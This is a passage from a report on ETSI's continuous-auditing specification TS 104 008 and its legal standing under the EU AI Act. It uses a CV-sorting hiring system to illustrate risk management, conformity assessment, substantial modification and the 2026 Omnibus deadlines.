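Article 25 of the AI Act gives the hiring company some help by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could require the model developer to offer an interface for test results and to announce changes. The Act does not set these terms, and a small hiring company may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

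Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is intended for, its acceptable uses, the format of its inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

That list does not include test results, which belong to separate technical documentation that the authorities can request. A regulator could therefore see a model's evaluation results while the company that uses the model to summarise CVs could not. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

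The Act therefore requires most model providers to describe their models to customers, but not to supply the regular, machine-readable results that nested operationalization depends on.

### A proposal for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models could fill this gap by using CABCA themselves, as *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026), a book chapter from Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposes. The chapter extends the method to the Act's duties for these models, including the additional ones for models with systemic risk. Software would gather data on the model's behaviour, compare its capabilities and risks with thresholds, and keep a "model compliance statement" up to date.

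The chapter's summary presents this as a framework and mentions no trial on a general-purpose model. The medical trial is no substitute for one, because a system that answers questions about images has a much narrower purpose than a model that can write software, summarise CVs and give legal advice.

That range of uses makes thresholds hard to justify, because the same error rate could be harmless in a draft poem but serious in a contract. The developer could publish separate results for common uses and let the companies that build on the model set the final thresholds.

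Thresholds for dangerous capabilities also work differently from those for faults. A high score on a hacking test may mean the model is working very well. If the score crosses the limit, the appropriate response may be to strengthen safeguards or restrict access, whereas CABCA's usual follow-up is to correct the system and measure it again.

The statement would also have no direct equivalent in the Act, which requires a declaration of conformity for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Customers could still find the statement useful if it included the results, the version tested and the date.

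Repeated checks would make sense even for a model that never changes after release, because people find new ways to misuse old models. The developer would have to keep adding tests, since repeating the original ones would mostly give the same results.

### Uptake by late 2026

There is little public evidence that companies use CABCA. In a report on the ETSI committee's June 2026 meeting, Fraunhofer FOKUS lists TS 104 008 among the committee's most significant recent results. It writes that the working group is now developing auditing procedures, test methods and documentation schemes that meet the Act's requirements and are practical for industry. The report names no company that uses the method. Fraunhofer FOKUS chairs the working group, so it is not an independent observer.

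Brown, who is independent of ETSI, calls the specification the most authoritative new document in its field. This is evidence that professionals are interested in the specification, but not that they use it. Brown also quotes an April 2026 letter from Australia's financial regulator, which had examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI. The regulator found that few of them had continuous monitoring that could detect problems such as drift and bias in good time. The letter concerns Australian firms and continuous monitoring in general, but it suggests that even large, regulated companies may have much to build before they can use CABCA.

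At least one software company, Knogin, sells a product based on the specification. Knogin claims to implement the method "end to end" on its product page, *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit* (May 2026). The page describes uses in policing, emergency services, healthcare and financial crime, but names no customers and gives no test results.

Some of the features it describes would fill gaps in TS 104 008. Conformity records are valid only for a limited period. The software also takes a fingerprint of each piece of evidence and combines them into a single fingerprint for the whole assessment cycle, which would reveal later changes. As with sealed measurements, the fingerprints cannot show whether the original evidence was complete or correct.

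Other features fit less well with ETSI's method. Knogin scores every system against the same nine quality criteria, taken from the working group's earlier report on testing. A standard list can't replace requirements based on the laws and risks that apply to a particular system. The software's weekly scans also focus on correctness, robustness and information security, while bias is part of the full monthly assessment. On that schedule, the hiring system could process more than 8,000 applications between two planned checks for bias.

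## What the specification counts for under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can use a "compliant" status from CABCA as evidence, but the status has no legal force of its own. The Act sets its own rules on what the provider must prove, who carries out the assessment and when a changed system must be reassessed.

### Evidence for the Act's duties

ETSI relates CABCA to seven of the Act's articles on high-risk systems. For the hiring system, the method could contribute the following:

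| Article | The provider's duty | What CABCA could supply | What the provider still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Documented risks, thresholds and results over time | Judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable |
| 11: Technical documentation | Describe the system and keep the description current | Dated test results and a history of changes | Describe the system's design and purpose |
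| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Regular measurements | Decide what level is appropriate |
| 17: Quality management | Have written procedures, including for tests and modifications | A test procedure with frequencies and responsible teams | Write the other procedures, such as for reporting serious incidents |
| 43: Conformity assessment | Demonstrate before sale that the system meets the requirements | Test results for the assessor | Complete the legal procedure |
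| 47: Declaration of conformity | Sign a declaration and keep it up to date | Much of the information it needs | Take legal responsibility |
| 72: Post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Measurements and alerts | Gather information that no metric covers |

The specification fits Articles 9 and 72 most closely. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and a provider using CABCA sets its metrics and thresholds before the first cycle. The cycle also produces the regular performance data that Article 72 calls for.

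Even here, a provider cannot rely on CABCA alone. Under CABCA, it can leave an accepted risk out of the assessment, but Article 9 still requires it to identify that risk and justify accepting it. Post-market monitoring also includes information from the organisations that use the system. If three employers report that their recruiters cannot understand the rankings, the provider has to consider those reports even if the system passes every metric.

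Like the declaration of conformity, CABCA's status reports identify the system and its provider, state that the system conforms and refer to the standards used. But the declaration covers every requirement that applies to the system, and by signing it the provider takes responsibility for all of them. Passing ten metrics is therefore not enough to support the declaration if the provider has never checked whether recruiters can oversee the system effectively.

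Clause 10.1 of the specification lists Article 17 of the Act twice, once for quality management and once, mistakenly, for post-market monitoring, which is in Article 72. Clause 4.1 gives the correct article. The mistake may have arisen because Article 17 requires the quality management system to include procedures for this monitoring. A company that copied the list from clause 10.1 into its compliance file would leave out Article 72.

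The worked examples cite Articles 9 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. As ETSI describes them, neither the support-ticket assistant nor the sales forecaster seems to be high-risk. ACME can still use the articles as a guide, but "conformant" would then mean that it had met a voluntary target.

### Presumption of conformity

The Act gives harmonised standards a legal effect that TS 104 008 lacks. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For example, if such a standard contained an accuracy test for hiring software, a provider that followed it could rely on the result, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why the system was not accurate enough. A provider that used its own test would have to show that the system was accurate enough.

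A document acquires this effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to write a standard in support of a law.
2. The organisation develops and adopts a European standard.
3. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and the legal requirements.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

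A harmonised standard has no such effect until the last step, when the European Commission publishes the reference. The Commission explained this in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. TS 104 008 has not been through any of the four steps.

The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers. A cited standard on accuracy would not help a provider prove that its system has adequate human oversight.

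ETSI's legal notice disclaims any guarantee that the document is technically sufficient or "conforms to any law". The wording is general and does not mention CABCA, but it means a provider should get its own legal advice before treating the specification as a route to compliance.

A provider can still use TS 104 008. If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV of the Act requires it to describe how it met the requirements and to list the other standards and specifications it used. The provider could list TS 104 008 there, but would have to explain why its metrics and thresholds are good enough.

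### The Commission's request for standards

ETSI is one of three European standards organisations, but the European Commission asked only the other two, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. It made this request in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a 2023 request to the same two organisations.

ETSI has a minor role under the Commission's standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission on how they have taken ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". They could therefore use ideas from TS 104 008, but the request does not require them to adopt any of it.

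The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It allows CEN and CENELEC to supplement the harmonised standards with other documents, such as technical specifications, but those documents would not give a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August 2025 deadline for the requested standards. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission said that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act and that development was continuing. In July, the EU's legislators still gave the delay as a reason for amending the Act. The Commission may have cited a standard since then, so a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on one. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027.

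### Whether the standards will require continuous assessment

ETSI predicts that future harmonised standards will "likely require continuous assessment", but gives no evidence. The Commission's request does not list continuous assessment as a subject. The closest item is the standard on quality management, which has to include post-market monitoring. That standard could require automated checks like CABCA's, or only require a provider to plan its monitoring and review the results every quarter.

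TS 104 008 itself would need considerable changes to become a harmonised standard. The European Commission uses a checklist to review drafts, and three of its criteria would cause difficulties:

- **No room for arbitrary choices.** TS 104 008 lets each provider choose its own metrics and thresholds.
- **Reproducible tests.** The specification describes how to organise tests but contains none.
- **Requirements for the product.** The checklist says that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources. Much of TS 104 008 is about the expertise, infrastructure and procedures a company needs.

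The last criterion would matter less for a standard on quality management, because Article 17 is itself about a company's procedures. CABCA would probably fit best in such a standard, as one of several monitoring methods.

The Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a way to cover Article 17. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. A company could therefore follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 104 008 and still need additional procedures to comply with Article 17.

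### The Ombudsman's request for openness

Outsiders have trouble checking ETSI's prediction because the standards committees do much of their work in private. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not go to anyone outside the participating bodies. Other people can comment during a public enquiry, but only after the committee has written a full draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the affiliations of the experts who write the AI standards. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients, and argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

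The Commission replied that companies have technical expertise and are the main users of the standards, so their active participation is reasonable. It also cited a questionnaire showing that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Without the experts' affiliations, however, outsiders cannot check how many of the independents also work for industry.

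The Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest can require disclosure of finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out in May 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

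More openness would help providers using CABCA prepare. If a committee published its discussion of fairness metrics, the hiring company could see which metrics it would probably need and start collecting the data for them.

### Who carries out the legal assessment

CABCA lets the provider choose between self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification. The AI Act usually leaves no such choice. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the procedure depends mainly on why a system counts as high-risk:

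| Type of high-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" | The provider chooses between internal control (Annex VI) and a notified body (Annex VII) |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement | Internal control by the provider (Annex VI) |
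| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the relevant product law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements |
| Products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles | No conformity assessment under the AI Act at present |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The hiring company therefore assesses its own system under Annex VI, without a notified body. It can pay an outside auditor for a CABCA certificate, but the certificate does not replace the legal procedure.

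Annex VI, reproduced in a guide to conformity assessment from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), sets out three steps for the provider. The provider first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that the development process and post-market monitoring match the documentation.

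CABCA's records would be useful for the second and third checks. If the provider promises weekly bias tests in its documentation but schedules them monthly in the operationalization specification, it can find the mismatch before it signs the declaration. However, ETSI's diagram of the Act shows only the Annex VII procedure, so a company providing hiring software could easily conclude that it needs a notified body.

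Harmonised standards make a bigger difference for biometric systems. A company that sells software to identify people in crowds from their faces must use a notified body if there is no cited standard or common specifications, and following TS 104 008 does not change that. If the system is for police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Jacobs and colleagues explain that an AI system in a product covered by Annex I is high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. They argue that this approach does not adequately consider the specific risks of AI. The requirement can depend on risks that have little to do with AI, so two similar AI components could face different rules if only one is in a product that needs an outside assessment.

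The Act also allows the Commission to require assessment by a notified body for hiring software and the other Annex III uses that now rely on internal control. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A provider that keeps good records of its measurements would be better prepared for such a change.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

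A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, made after the system goes on the market or into service. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

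Under Article 43(4), which AESIA reproduces in its guide, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A model that the provider retrains monthly may not "continue to learn" in the strict sense, but the definition of substantial modification in Article 3 also excludes planned changes.

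Suppose the hiring company's initial documentation says it will retrain its model every month on the previous year's job applications, keeping the inputs, type of model and purpose the same. The documentation also requires a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.80 and an equal opportunity difference of no more than 5 percentage points before each release. After the June retraining, the ratio is 0.84 and the difference is 3 points. The change is within the plan, so the company does not need a new conformity assessment.

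In September, the company retrains the model on employers' staff records so that employers can also use it to decide whom to promote. The weekly check of job applicants still gives a ratio of 0.84, and the CABCA status remains "compliant". But the original conformity assessment covered only recruitment, so the company needs a new one. None of its existing metrics would reveal this because they measure only job applicants.

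A failed check also does not settle whether the system has been substantially modified. If the ratio falls to 0.75 because different people start applying for jobs, the company has to correct the problem, but there has been no substantial modification because the system itself has not changed.

Correcting a problem found in an audit could count as a substantial modification under the Act. In ETSI's second example, ACME responds to data drift by retraining its forecasting model and changing how it scales the inputs. A provider that did this to a high-risk system would have to check both changes against those planned in its initial conformity assessment. CABCA's follow-up step measures the system again but does not include this legal check.

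The hardest cases are unplanned changes that leave the system's purpose the same. Suppose the hiring company replaces the language model that summarises CVs, and every metric still passes. The results are good evidence that the change has not harmed accuracy or increased gender bias. But the new summaries might be so fluent that recruiters stop reading the original CVs, which would weaken human oversight. Someone at the company has to consider the requirements the metrics do not cover and record a decision.

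CABCA could help a provider write a good plan for future changes, because the operationalization specification already contains the metrics, thresholds and test methods. But a provider might be tempted to make the plan too broad, for example by allowing retraining on "any relevant data", and then treat almost every change as planned. Providers of hiring software assess the plan themselves, so outsiders might not object before the system goes on sale.

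These rules also limit an original attraction of continuous certification, which was that a company could retrain its model without making the certificate obsolete. Under the AI Act, a company can avoid a new legal assessment after retraining if the change is within its plan or is otherwise not substantial. If an employer substantially modifies the hiring system and the system remains high-risk, the employer becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties.

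### Current dates and guidance

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's legislators amended the Act. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk requirements were due to apply. The new dates below are from Leaseurope, a federation representing the leasing industry:

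| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so it no longer follows the procedure that Jacobs and colleagues describe for Section A products. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to the rules for machinery. Those additions should apply by 2 August 2028 and will include quality management and post-market monitoring.

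Two other amendments affect companies that already use CABCA. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, though TS 104 008 still requires an organisation-wide literacy programme. The European Parliament and Council also extended the exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. An employer could now use this exception to test its hiring software for ethnic bias.

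Article 72 requires a written post-market monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan by 2 February 2026, but the Commission later proposed replacing the template with guidance. Neither seems to be available yet, so a provider cannot check whether CABCA's records contain everything the Commission will expect in the plan.

In its February reply, the European Commission wrote that it could issue more general guidance to fill the gaps left by the delayed standards. It was not planning common specifications at that point, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

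### Whether to adopt the method now

In early December 2026, a provider of hiring software has about a year before the high-risk requirements apply. Waiting for the final standards may leave it only a few months to build its measuring system. If it starts weekly checks in February 2027, it will have more than 40 results by 2 December. It can use them to see how much the ratio varies by chance, find incomplete logs and set more realistic thresholds.

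Much of this work will be useful whatever the standards contain. Any provider of a high-risk system needs reliable logs, a record of each model version and a list of the laws that apply. If a new standard requires a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.80, the provider can change the threshold in its operationalization specification. It can also recalculate earlier results if it has kept the totals.

The provider would have more trouble if the standard required a different metric. If the provider had measured only the disparate impact ratio and the standard required the equal opportunity difference, recruiters would have to judge whether rejected applicants were suitable, and the company may already have deleted their CVs. The provider could reduce this risk by having recruiters assess a small random sample of rejected applicants every month from the start.

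Early adoption can also give a company false confidence. After a year of passing results, managers may assume the legal assessment is a formality, even though the results cover only the requirements the company chose to measure. Before the first audit cycle, the company should compare its metrics with the Act and record which duties need other evidence.

The hiring company has a fairly strong case for starting now, as long as it treats the metrics as provisional. It should spend most of its early budget on collecting good evidence and wait before paying for a certificate whose criteria may soon change. A company selling face recognition has a more urgent task. It may need a notified body, so it should find out early whether one is available. The online shop's forecaster has no high-risk deadline to meet, so its provider can decide based only on whether better monitoring would save more than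 it costs.
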